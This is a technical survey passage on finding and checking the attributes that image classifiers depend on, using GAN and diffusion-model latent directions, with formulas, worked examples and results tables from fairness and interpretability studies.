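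The medical study does not settle whether the generator had to be trained with the classifier. Lang and colleagues gave the same reason for doing so as the original StylEx study, that a standard generator may leave out subtle features, but they reported no results from a standard generator on their eight tasks. Eyeliner is fairly conspicuous, so a standard generator might have revealed it, as it revealed useful attributes for the face classifiers.

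### Cost and more recent alternatives

A researcher can use one standard face generator to study any number of face classifiers, while StylEx requires a new generator for each. In the medical study, training took eight days on four of Google's TPUv3 processors. StylEx also works best on standardized images, such as X-rays, and can perform poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary widely.

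Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found StylEx hard to reproduce because training was slow and the original description left out details. Another team, in a replication also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system because the training code was missing. Lang and colleagues have since released sample training code.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) also criticizes StylEx, arguing that it finds only a limited range of attributes and may overlook others that strongly affect the classifier. Some recent work on medical images uses other designs. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method that uses gradients from disease classifiers to guide a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator. The method can add lesions to an image of a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels, whereas the standard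 StyleGAN2 failed to produce disease in this type of image.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) instead edits images without a classifier. It uses StyleGAN with contrastive analysis, which separates what two groups of images have in common from what is specific to one of them. The researchers reported better image quality than earlier methods on three medical data sets, with each edit taking 0.25 seconds. If the groups are healthy and diseased patients, a generator can learn from their differences to draw disease. But those differences may not match what a particular classifier uses, so a researcher would still have to measure the classifier's response to each edit.

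## How can a discovered attribute be checked?

Both kinds of search end with a person watching a traversal and naming what changes. Someone auditing a gender classifier might write down "hair length" and conclude that the classifier relies on it. That conclusion can be wrong if something else changes along with the hair and the viewer doesn't notice. It can also be wrong if the search compared hundreds of directions and kept the one with the highest score, because that score is partly luck. The classifier may also respond to the change in generated images but not in photographs.

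### Attributes that change unseen

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky illustrate entanglement with hats and glasses. People often wear hats and sunglasses together outdoors, so a GAN may learn to link the two. A direction that adds glasses would then also add a hat. If an auditor tests a hat classifier with this direction, the classifier's output rises, which makes it seem to rely on glasses even though it may only be recognizing the hat.

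They correct the edit using a flat boundary in latent space for each attribute. Let w_g and w_h be the vectors of length 1 perpendicular to the boundaries for glasses and hats. The glasses score of a code z is w_g·z + b_g, where b_g is an offset. It is positive for faces with glasses and negative for faces without. The corrected edit is

z′ = z − 2 · [(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − c²)] · (w_g − c·w_h)

where c = w_g·w_h is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The vector w_g − c·w_h is the glasses direction without its hat component, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The fraction sets the distance so that the glasses score changes sign and keeps its size.

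Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with w_h = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8) and offsets of zero. The code (−1, −0.5) scores −1 for both attributes, so the face has neither a hat nor glasses. Moving along w_g until the glasses score reaches 1 leads to (0.2, 1.1), where the hat score is 0.2 and a hat appears. The corrected edit leads to (−1, 2), where the glasses score is also 1 but the hat score is still −1.

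The corrected edit has to move 2.5 instead of 2. With a cosine of 0.99, the distance would be about 14, and the generator would probably produce a distorted image. The method can therefore fail to separate two attributes that are very closely linked.

An auditor can treat a discovered direction in the same way, by removing its component along a suspected attribute and scoring what is left. If the effect disappears, the suspected attribute probably caused it. An auditor who suspects several attributes should remove them together, because removing one at a time can bring back part of an earlier one. The correction covers only attributes the auditor has thought of and has labels for. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that other attributes can still change.

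Edits toward rare combinations of attributes need particular care. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed perceived gender while trying to keep the eyebrows the same, and measured how much the score of an arched-eyebrow classifier changed. The score changed by 0.41 when the target was a masculine-looking face with arched eyebrows, a combination found in 2.3% of the training images, and by 0.094 when the target was a feminine-looking face without arched eyebrows, found in 33.7%. The classifier may have been less accurate on the rare faces, or the generator may have failed to preserve the eyebrows.

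### Measuring what else changed

A second classifier, trained to recognize many attributes, can help find unseen changes. The auditor runs it on the images before and after the edit and counts how many labels differ. However, these counts depend on the classifier's threshold between "yes" and "no".

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* when they compared generated images with the photographs used to develop the generators. They used the same attribute classifier to label 10,000 generated faces and a set of real ones from CelebA, then compared how often each attribute occurred. The average difference in frequency was 3.25 percentage points for attributes such as smiling, youth and heavy makeup, but only 0.71 for attributes such as glasses, hats and baldness.

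Their explanation is that many faces lie close to the classifier's threshold for the first group of attributes and few do for the second. If f is the density of the classifier's scores, t the threshold and δ a small shift in every score, the share of positive labels changes by

∫ f(x) dx, from t − δ to t

Suppose an edit raises every image's score by 0.1 on each of two attributes. If the density of scores near the threshold is 0.3 for the first attribute and 0.005 for the second, about 3% of the first attribute's labels change but only 0.05% of the second's. An auditor who counted changed labels would wrongly conclude that the edit affected the first attribute far more.

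Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a classifier that had a different architecture, so the cause is probably the position of the threshold rather than the type of network. They did not study latent directions, but the same reasoning applies to edits. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by comparing the average change in the score, scaled by the score's normal variation, instead of counting labels. The flip rate of the classifier under study has the same weakness, because it depends on how many test faces start near the decision threshold.

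Human judgments are a useful second measurement, but they take a lot of work. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes a test of three face recognition models that used 10,200 generated faces in 48,000 pairs. The researchers collected 555,000 human annotations of single attributes and of whether two images seemed to show the same person.

### Labeled directions as a yardstick

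Comparing a discovered direction with directions for known attributes also helps. Denton and colleagues built a set of these directions for their smile classifier from the attribute labels in CelebA. They used an encoder to convert the labeled photographs into latent codes, then took the unit vector perpendicular to each attribute's boundary as its labeled attribute vector.

Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so a simple makeup vector might also add a smile. To prevent this, the researchers made smiling equally common among faces with and without each attribute. They also balanced the "male" label, but did not build a gender vector because it would only combine features that people associate with gender. They recommend editing observable features instead.

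They then moved generated faces one unit along each vector and counted how often the prediction flipped.

| Direction | "Not smiling" to "smiling" | "Smiling" to "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Facial hair made the classifier less likely to predict a smile, and makeup made it more likely. If a search on this classifier returned an attribute that flipped only 3% of the predictions at a comparable step length, the auditor would know that the search had missed attributes with stronger effects. If a labeled vector and a discovered direction produce the same visible change, the labeled vector can also support the name given to the direction.

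A vector can also change attributes other than the intended one. Denton and colleagues discarded the vector for high cheekbones because it visibly changed the mouth, and a smile classifier should respond to that change. The makeup vector also changed the hair, so part of the 12.4% measured for makeup may come from the change in hair. They checked by eye that the expression stayed the same along the other vectors, but left a larger test with human participants to future work.

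### Necessity and sufficiency

The flip rates for the smile classifier come from moving every face the same way, whether or not it already had the attribute. Adding an attribute to faces that lack it and removing it from faces that have it are different tests. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, measure them separately. Let a mean that an attribute is present and a′ that it is absent, and let y be the positive prediction and y′ the negative one. Their two scores are

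NEC = P(y′ after setting the attribute to a′ | a, y)

SUF = P(y after setting the attribute to a | a′, y′)

Among images that have the attribute and a positive prediction, the necessity score (NEC) is the share that lose the positive prediction when the attribute is removed. Among images that have neither, the sufficiency score (SUF) is the share that gain a positive prediction when the attribute is added.

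Suppose an auditor generates 200 faces to test whether lipstick affects a gender classifier, with "female" as the positive prediction.

| | Classified "female" | Classified "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 60 | 10 |
| No lipstick | 40 | 90 |

Removing lipstick from the 60 faces in the first cell changes 3 predictions to "male", so NEC is 3/60, or 0.05. Adding lipstick to the 90 faces in the last cell changes 45 to "female", so SUF is 45/90, or 0.50. Lipstick is therefore often sufficient for the prediction "female" but rarely necessary for it. The combined flip rate, 48 out of 150 or 32%, does not show this difference.

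Alipour and colleagues applied the scores to a classifier that predicts whether CelebA's annotators would call a face attractive. They used 200 faces from StyleGAN2 and six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, mustache, youth and maleness. A small network, trained with an attribute classifier, converted each latent code into one with the requested attributes. They computed separate scores for increasing and decreasing each attribute.

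Increasing makeup, blondness or youth, or decreasing maleness or baldness, was most often enough to change the classification from "not attractive" to "attractive". Among faces already classified as attractive, increasing baldness, mustache or maleness most often changed the classification to "not attractive".

Alipour and colleagues also checked their method on a logistic regression, a simple model whose coefficients show how much weight it gives each attribute. The scores largely matched the coefficients. For example, youth and makeup had high positive coefficients and the highest sufficiency scores. But the regression received attribute scores instead of images, so this check provides little evidence about whether the edits changed only one visible attribute. Alipour and colleagues assumed that the six attributes were independent and acknowledge that their method does not disentangle them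 well. Necessity and sufficiency measure the size of an effect, but the auditor still has to find out which attribute causes it.

### Scores inflated by selection

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose an auditor scores 512 directions on 100 faces each, using the average signed change in the logit. Every direction has a true average effect of zero, but the changes vary between faces with a standard deviation of 1, so each score has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 512 scores will be about 0.30. With the 9,088 style channels of a large StyleGAN2, it would be about 0.38. A direction with a true effect of 0.2 could easily rank below several that have no effect.

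Scoring the leading directions on new faces solves this problem. The expected score of a direction with no effect falls to zero, while that of the direction with a real effect stays near 0.2. Because only a few directions remain, the auditor can use 10,000 new faces for each, which reduces the standard error to 0.01. For mean absolute changes, the auditor should compare the new score with those of random directions on the same faces.

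An optimized direction needs the same check, even though it wasn't chosen from a list. The search adjusts hundreds of numbers to suit the faces it uses, so the direction may work less well on others. If an auditor runs the search from ten starting points and keeps the best result, that is another selection, so the final score should come from faces not used in the search or the selection.

The same applies to choices made by hand, such as the step length or the layers to edit. It is also important to keep all photographs of one person in the same set. CelebA contains 20 photographs of each celebrity, and its official training, validation and test sets contain different people.

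### Effects that exist only on generated images

Newly generated faces share the generator's flaws, so they cannot show whether an effect also occurs in photographs. The simplest check is to compare the classifier's errors on real photographs with and without the attribute. Denton and colleagues reported error rates for their smile classifier that make this comparison possible.

| Attribute | Smiles missed, with attribute | Smiles missed, without | False smiles, with attribute | False smiles, without |
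|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 4.2% | 11.3% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Heavy makeup | 4.1% | 9.8% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| Goatee | 13.0% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 14.7% |
| Stubble | 8.1% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Young | 6.5% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 17.7% |

If lipstick makes a smile prediction more likely, the classifier should miss fewer smiles on people who wear it and predict more smiles that are not there. Both are true for lipstick and makeup. Goatees and stubble show the opposite pattern, as expected from the edits. The results for youth match the edits only in part. Making generated faces younger mostly removed smile predictions, so the classifier should have missed more smiles in photographs of young people, but it missed fewer.

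The groups with and without lipstick are not matched, so the agreement is much weaker evidence. The classifier missed 5.0% of smiles on women and 11.2% on men, and women wear lipstick far more often, so gender could account for most of the lipstick result. A better comparison would use women with and without lipstick who are similar in age, pose and expression.

Matching can change the conclusion. For example, the skin-color bias seen in photographs did not appear in the matched faces that Balakrishnan and colleagues generated. Matching real photographs on every relevant attribute takes a large collection, and rare combinations, such as women with beards, may be missing.

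### Retraining on balanced data

An auditor who can retrain the classifier can also check a discovered attribute by removing its correlation with the target in the training data. If the classifier relied on the attribute because of that correlation, the retrained classifier should depend on it less.

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed perceived gender in generated images and measured how classifiers for 26 other CelebA attributes responded. They then added 160,000 pairs of generated images to the original training photographs and retrained the classifiers. The images in each pair had opposite gender scores but the same score for the target attribute. When they repeated the test, the average change in score had fallen from 0.09 to 0.06 for attributes with reliable labels that do not depend on gender, such as glasses and smiling. It fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for attributes that annotators seemed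 to label differently for men and women, and from 0.12 to 0.09 for those with inconsistent labels.

Some of this improvement was almost inevitable, because both images in a pair carried the same label during retraining, which taught the classifiers to ignore the kind of edit used in the test. Results on real photographs are more informative. For the first group of attributes, the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases missed fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell slightly from 83.9 to 83.0.

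They also tested whether generated images help without the balancing. The difference between men and women on validation photographs was 19.7 points when they added only the first image of each pair and 16.1 when they added both, so the benefit came from balancing. Balancing worked best when the target and gender were not too strongly correlated, so retraining is a less reliable check for the biases most closely tied to the target.

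Retraining produces a new classifier, so it tests an explanation for the bias more than it tests the original classifier. If the dependence remains after balancing, the cause may be an attribute that the balancing did not cover.

### Passing a counterfactual test does not guarantee equal treatment

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) show in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that a classifier can still treat men and women unequally even if its predictions hardly change when a developer edits one attribute.

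They edited real photographs instead of generated faces, using a model that follows text instructions. The edits changed features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline from masculine to feminine or the reverse. From 720 edited CelebA photographs, they kept the 230 that at least three of five annotators marked as correct. Five other annotators confirmed that 97% of these showed the intended change and that 96% preserved hair color and smiling.

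Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize blond hair, one normally and one with a penalty for responding differently to a photograph and its edited version. They measured the share of predictions that the edits changed. On the original test photographs, they compared men and women with the same true hair color and measured the largest difference in how often the classifier gave them a particular prediction. They also edited hair length and counted how many predictions changed.

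| Training | Changed by editing sex-related features | Difference between men and women | Changed by editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 15.27% |
| With the penalty | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 20.37% |
| With the penalty and a reference classifier | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 10.85% |

The penalty made the classifier respond much less to the edited features, but the difference between men and women grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but was meant to stay unchanged in the edits. A classifier that learns to ignore beards and jawlines can still use hair length, and this one relied on it more than before. Jung and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, if a classifier passes the counterfactual test, its sensitivity to such a correlated attribute limits how large the group difference can be.

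The classifier in the last row was also trained to imitate the normally trained classifier's average response to each photograph and its edited version. This reduced its reliance on hair length and removed most of the group difference, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

Equal treatment of groups does not rule out reliance on the edited features, so an auditor needs to measure both. On a second collection of faces, where the classifiers predicted smiling, one method designed to equalize groups reduced the difference between them from 7.66 to 2.15 points. Editing sex-related features still changed 16.07% of its predictions, compared with 18.06% after normal training.

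### A procedure for either search

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Choose the scoring rule, the step lengths and the smallest effect worth reporting. Set aside latent codes that the search will not use.
2. **Run the search and keep several candidates.** Record how many directions a ready-made list contained, or how many starting points a guided search used.
3. **Have people describe the traversals.** Use new faces, hide the classifier's output, and ask for every visible change, including changes to the target attribute.
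4. **Measure other attributes.** Run an attribute classifier before and after each edit, and compare average scores instead of counting labels. Have people check a sample.
5. **Separate the suspects.** Build a labeled vector for each attribute that changed. Edit each one alone while holding the others constant, and reject edits that distort the image or change the target.
6. **Score the corrected directions on the reserved codes.** Include random directions and labeled vectors for comparison. Report necessity and sufficiency with their margins of error, at more than one step length.
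7. **Test real photographs.** Compare photographs that match in everything except the attribute, or edit photographs and have people verify the edits. If the effect does not appear, report it as a finding about generated images only.
8. **Retrain if possible.** Balance the attribute in the training data, then repeat the tests on generated images and on real photographs that were not used in training.
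9. **Compare error rates between groups.** Do this on real photographs even if the classifier passes every counterfactual test. If a difference remains, look for correlated attributes that the edits left unchanged.

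## Do the two searches work the same way in diffusion models?

Both searches also work in diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for making images from text. But a researcher first has to decide which of the model's many numbers to treat as the latent code. Guided search has produced single directions that flip about 96% of a face classifier's decisions, and PCA finds pose, gender and age, as it does in GANs. These results come from separate studies with different models, so they don't show which search is better at finding what a classifier relies on.

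### Choosing a latent code

Training a diffusion model starts with real images and adds random noise to them. If x_0 is the original image, its noisy version at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and α_t falls toward 0 as t increases. A neural network learns to predict ε from x_t. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean picture is left.

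The starting noise has as many numbers as the image, 196,608 for a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, and every step produces another set. One candidate for a latent code is h-space, the activations in the deepest layer of the denoising network. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) studied a model in which this layer has 32,768 numbers at each step. Swapping these activations between two images exchanged high-level features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place, so h-space describes only part of the image.

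The diffusion autoencoder has a closer equivalent to W space. It adds an encoder that compresses an image into a semantic code, typically 512 numbers, which the denoising network receives along with the noisy image. Moving the code along one direction can add or remove a mustache on any face. The starting noise still controls small details, such as earrings and how individual hairs lie. A search that changes only the semantic code could therefore miss a gender classifier's dependence on earrings.

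### A guided direction from one image

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, search the semantic code using only the classifier's outputs. They choose one source image x, keep its starting noise fixed, and look for an edited image x̃ that lowers

L = f(x̃) + λ·s(x, x̃)

Here f is the classifier's score for the image's current label, s is the LPIPS measure of how different two images look, and λ is 1. The search has four steps:

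1. Add random shifts to the semantic code and generate an image from each shifted code.
2. Record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance for every image.
3. Train a small network, called the proxy, to predict these two numbers from the code.
4. Calculate the derivatives of the proxy, which stand in for those of the classifier.

The results stopped improving after about 8,000 images, far fewer than the millions of predictions Li and Xu's search would need without access to gradients.

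The proxy supplies two kinds of direction. The g-direction is the gradient of the predicted loss at the original code, and moving against it lowers the loss fastest. The h-directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, sorted by the absolute size of their eigenvalues. They are perpendicular, so they should change different attributes.

The classifier only partly guides the h-directions. The LPIPS distance is at its minimum at the source image, so its gradient there is close to zero and the g-direction should depend almost entirely on the classifier. But the distance's second derivatives are not zero there, and they are largest along the directions that change the image's appearance most. An h-direction can therefore rank highly because it changes the image strongly, as a SeFa direction does, even if the classifier's output barely changes.

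### How many decisions one direction flips

To apply a direction to a new image, Sobieski and Biecek try 128 step lengths between 0 and 3 and keep the result with the lowest loss. They compare a single g-direction with three methods that also use diffusion models. TiME needs the classifier's outputs and training data, but not its gradients. DiME and ACE use the gradients and optimize each image separately. The table shows the flip rates.

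| Images and classifier | One g-direction | TiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.0% | 89.9% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| CelebA, age | 96.0% | 84.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| CelebA, smile | 97.2% | 89.9% | 97.2% | 97.6% |

One shared direction flipped about as many labels as changes tailored to each face did. Choosing the step length separately for each face makes this easier than using a fixed step would. Sobieski and Biecek did not test random or unsupervised directions, so it is unclear how much of the flip rate depends on guidance from the classifier.

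On chest X-rays from CheXpert, one g-direction flipped 91% of decisions for pleural effusion, 78% for atelectasis and 75% for lung lesions. The diffusion autoencoder had learned from X-rays without the classifier, so flipping a medical classifier's decisions does not always require classifier-specific training. For atelectasis, the best h-direction flipped 99%, so the gradient at one image can be far from the best direction.

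### What the direction changes

Sobieski and Biecek repeated the age search from five source images. The flip rates were all close to 96%, but the directions had different effects on the eyes and chin. A search from only one source image would find only one of these directions.

A single direction also changed different features on different people. One age direction changed a woman's skin and mouth, but on two men it mainly changed the upper lip, perhaps because older men in the photographs often have mustaches. On CelebA-HQ, the age direction changed an average of 4.5 attributes per face, compared with 1.5 for ACE. The smile direction mostly changed the lips and teeth, a trivial solution that the loss does not discourage.

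Sobieski and Biecek calculate a heatmap from the traversal to find out which changes matter. For each pixel, they divide every change in the classifier's score by the change in that pixel, average the results, and multiply by the pixel's total change. When one edit removed a smile, the heatmap emphasized the teeth and almost ignored a hair clip that had also changed. However, the formula assigns the whole change in score to every pixel, so two pixels that change at a steady rate get the same value even if the classifier uses only one of them. Editing the teeth and the hair clip separately would be a better test.

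Sobieski and Biecek also applied a diffusion autoencoder trained on CelebA faces to an ImageNet classifier. One direction changed 91% of the decisions from "military uniform" to "pajama", and another changed 88% from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar". They take this as evidence that the method works outside the generator's training data. But a generator trained on faces has had little chance to learn how banjos differ from guitars, so many of these changes may come from distortions that don't correspond to any recognizable attribute.

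### Adversarial gradients

Searches that use the classifier's gradient are especially likely to flip the label without changing the image meaningfully. The gradient shows which pixel changes would raise a label's probability fastest. These changes are often faint patterns that people cannot interpret, in which case the gradient is called adversarial. The problem gets worse during denoising, because the intermediate images are much noisier than the photographs classifiers normally receive.

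Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, filter the gradient with a second opinion from the diffusion model. They edit one image at a time instead of looking for a shared direction, and they use a model that denoises a compressed version of the image. If c is the desired class, Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is proportional to the difference between the network's noise predictions with and without the class label, so the diffusion model provides its own estimate of how to make an image look more like class c. At each step, Farid and colleagues compare this estimate with the classifier's gradient at every position in the compressed image, and set the gradient to zero wherever the angle between the two exceeds a threshold.

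On ImageNet, the search flipped 98.4% of decisions without the filter and 83.1% with it. The filtered images were more realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 14.0 instead of 21.7, so comparing the two versions by flip rate alone would favor the one with less realistic images.

The filter may also hide biases. If a gender classifier relies on hair length, the edit to hair length remains only if the diffusion model also associates longer hair with women. A dependence on a text marker at the edge of an X-ray would probably stay hidden, because nothing would lead the diffusion model to associate the marker with disease. Changes to the target attribute itself should pass easily, so the filter favors this trivial solution.

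Farid and colleagues found errors that also occurred in real photographs. They edited misclassified images until the classifier gave the right answer. To make it recognize a young bald eagle, the edit added the white head that only adults have. They then collected photographs from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of young bald eagles, 74% of painted wooden spoons and 48% of closed-toe sandals wrong. Testing comparable photographs of adult eagles would have shown more directly how much the white head matters.

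### Directions found without a classifier

Haas and colleagues ran PCA on h-space. They generated many images, recorded the activations at every denoising step, and calculated the components for each step separately. Each direction combines the components of the same rank from all steps, so the first direction is made up of the first components. In a model trained on celebrity portraits, leading directions changed pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the image, and longer random directions damaged it.

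These components missed local changes, such as closing the eyes. A second method found some of these changes by searching for the directions that most alter the network's noise prediction for one image. As in SeFa, these directions are eigenvectors of a matrix JᵀJ, where J now contains the derivatives of the noise prediction with respect to the activations. Directions found on one face had similar effects on other faces.

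Researchers disagree about how well such local directions generalize. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that different images share directions, which makes it possible to derive global ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) argues that a training-free method of this kind fails to produce global directions for many interesting attributes. It proposes learning the directions instead, with a discriminator to keep the edited images realistic.

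Stable Diffusion generates many kinds of images from text, so the search has to be limited to one subject. *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) does this with about 100 unlabeled images of the subject, such as faces. It learns directions much as LatentCLR does, but compares noise predictions instead of GAN activations. In about 7 hours, it learned 100 face directions, including ones for lipstick and eyeglasses.

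Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, argue that NoiseCLR's directions can be arbitrary and hard to interpret. Their own method starts from a text prompt and about 5,000 images that the model generates for it. They convert the images into features with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space, and run PCA on those features. For each component v_i, they train a small add-on to the diffusion model, called a slider, by minimizing

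1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

where Δφ_i is the change that the slider causes in the CLIP features. Finding 64 directions takes less than two hours on one graphics processor. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether the sliders made images more varied and useful, not whether a classifier responded to them. A researcher could score the sliders with a gender classifier, but attributes that CLIP represents poorly, or that vary little for the prompt, would probably still be missing.

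### Attributes from a text list

*Explaining in Diffusion* replaces latent directions with text. Its method, DiffEx, uses a model that processes both images and text to write a hierarchical list of attributes, with "beard" above "goatee", for instance. An editing tool applies an attribute s to N images, and the score is the classifier's average output C on the edited images g(x_i, s):

f(s) = (1/N) · Σ C(g(x_i, s))

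DiffEx scores the broad groups first, keeps the best few, and adds more specific attributes only if they raise the score. This saves computation but can discard attributes that matter only in combination. In one example, changing lip color or eye makeup alone had little effect on an age classifier's prediction, but changing both lowered the predicted age considerably.

The method found that a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to predict "dog", so the collar is a clear biased attribute. Each attribute has a name from the start, so nobody has to interpret a traversal. But the method misses any dependence that the model did not list, just as a search through a list of directions would miss any dependence not on that list.

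The comparison with StylEx is weak. DiffEx listed more attributes in most domains, but the StylEx attributes appear to come from the original StylEx paper, which used different classifiers. In a test with 35 people, 88.4% of answers correctly identified what had changed in a bird image with DiffEx, compared with 76.5% with StylEx. Only the DiffEx images came with the attribute's name, which could easily explain the difference. Another 50 people rated DiffEx's edits only 3.2 out of 5 for avoiding unrelated changes.

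### Which GAN findings carry over

Entanglement also occurs in diffusion models. Haas and colleagues used labels to fit a direction for glasses and measured its effects with CLIP. The direction changed the score for glasses by only 0.32, but changed the scores for age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. Removing its overlap with other attributes reduced the effects on age and gender to 0.13 and 0.07, but increased the effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36. The correction can therefore reduce entanglement with some attributes while increasing it with another.

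Guided search also works in both kinds of generator. When Sobieski and Biecek applied their method to StyleGAN-XL, one g-direction flipped 76% of age decisions and 92% of smile decisions, somewhat fewer than in the diffusion autoencoder. They attribute the gap to the GAN's lower-quality images and reconstructions. They also reused the settings from their diffusion experiments, which may have put the GAN at a disadvantage.

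These diffusion studies did not test Li and Xu's main findings. Sobieski and Biecek did not plant biases or penalize changes to the target attribute, and Haas and colleagues did not use their principal components to study a classifier. One direct test would be to run PCA on the semantic codes of a diffusion autoencoder, score the components on Sobieski and Biecek's age classifier with the same choice of step lengths, and compare them with the g-direction.

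### Generators that cover many kinds of images

A generator with broad coverage lets researchers study classifiers of whole scenes without training a new model for each. For example, DiffEx found that adding a tractor or a dirt road made a scene classifier more likely to label an image "rural". However, Farid and colleagues warn that general-purpose diffusion models may perform poorly on biomedical data and reproduce social biases.

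Because Stable Diffusion can make images of many subjects, an unsupervised list of directions also depends on which subject the researcher chooses. Across all its images, the largest variation probably separates cars from faces, a difference unrelated to what a gender classifier measures. NoiseCLR therefore needs a set of example images, and SliderSpace needs a prompt. Even within one subject, the structure may be less regular than in portraits. Haas and colleagues got less interpretable components from models of churches and bedrooms than from their face model, which used aligned images.

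In guided search, a text-to-image model's broad coverage makes the trivial solution possible again. Unlike Li and Xu's cat generator, the model can also make dogs, so the easiest way to change a cat classifier's output may be to replace the cat with a dog.
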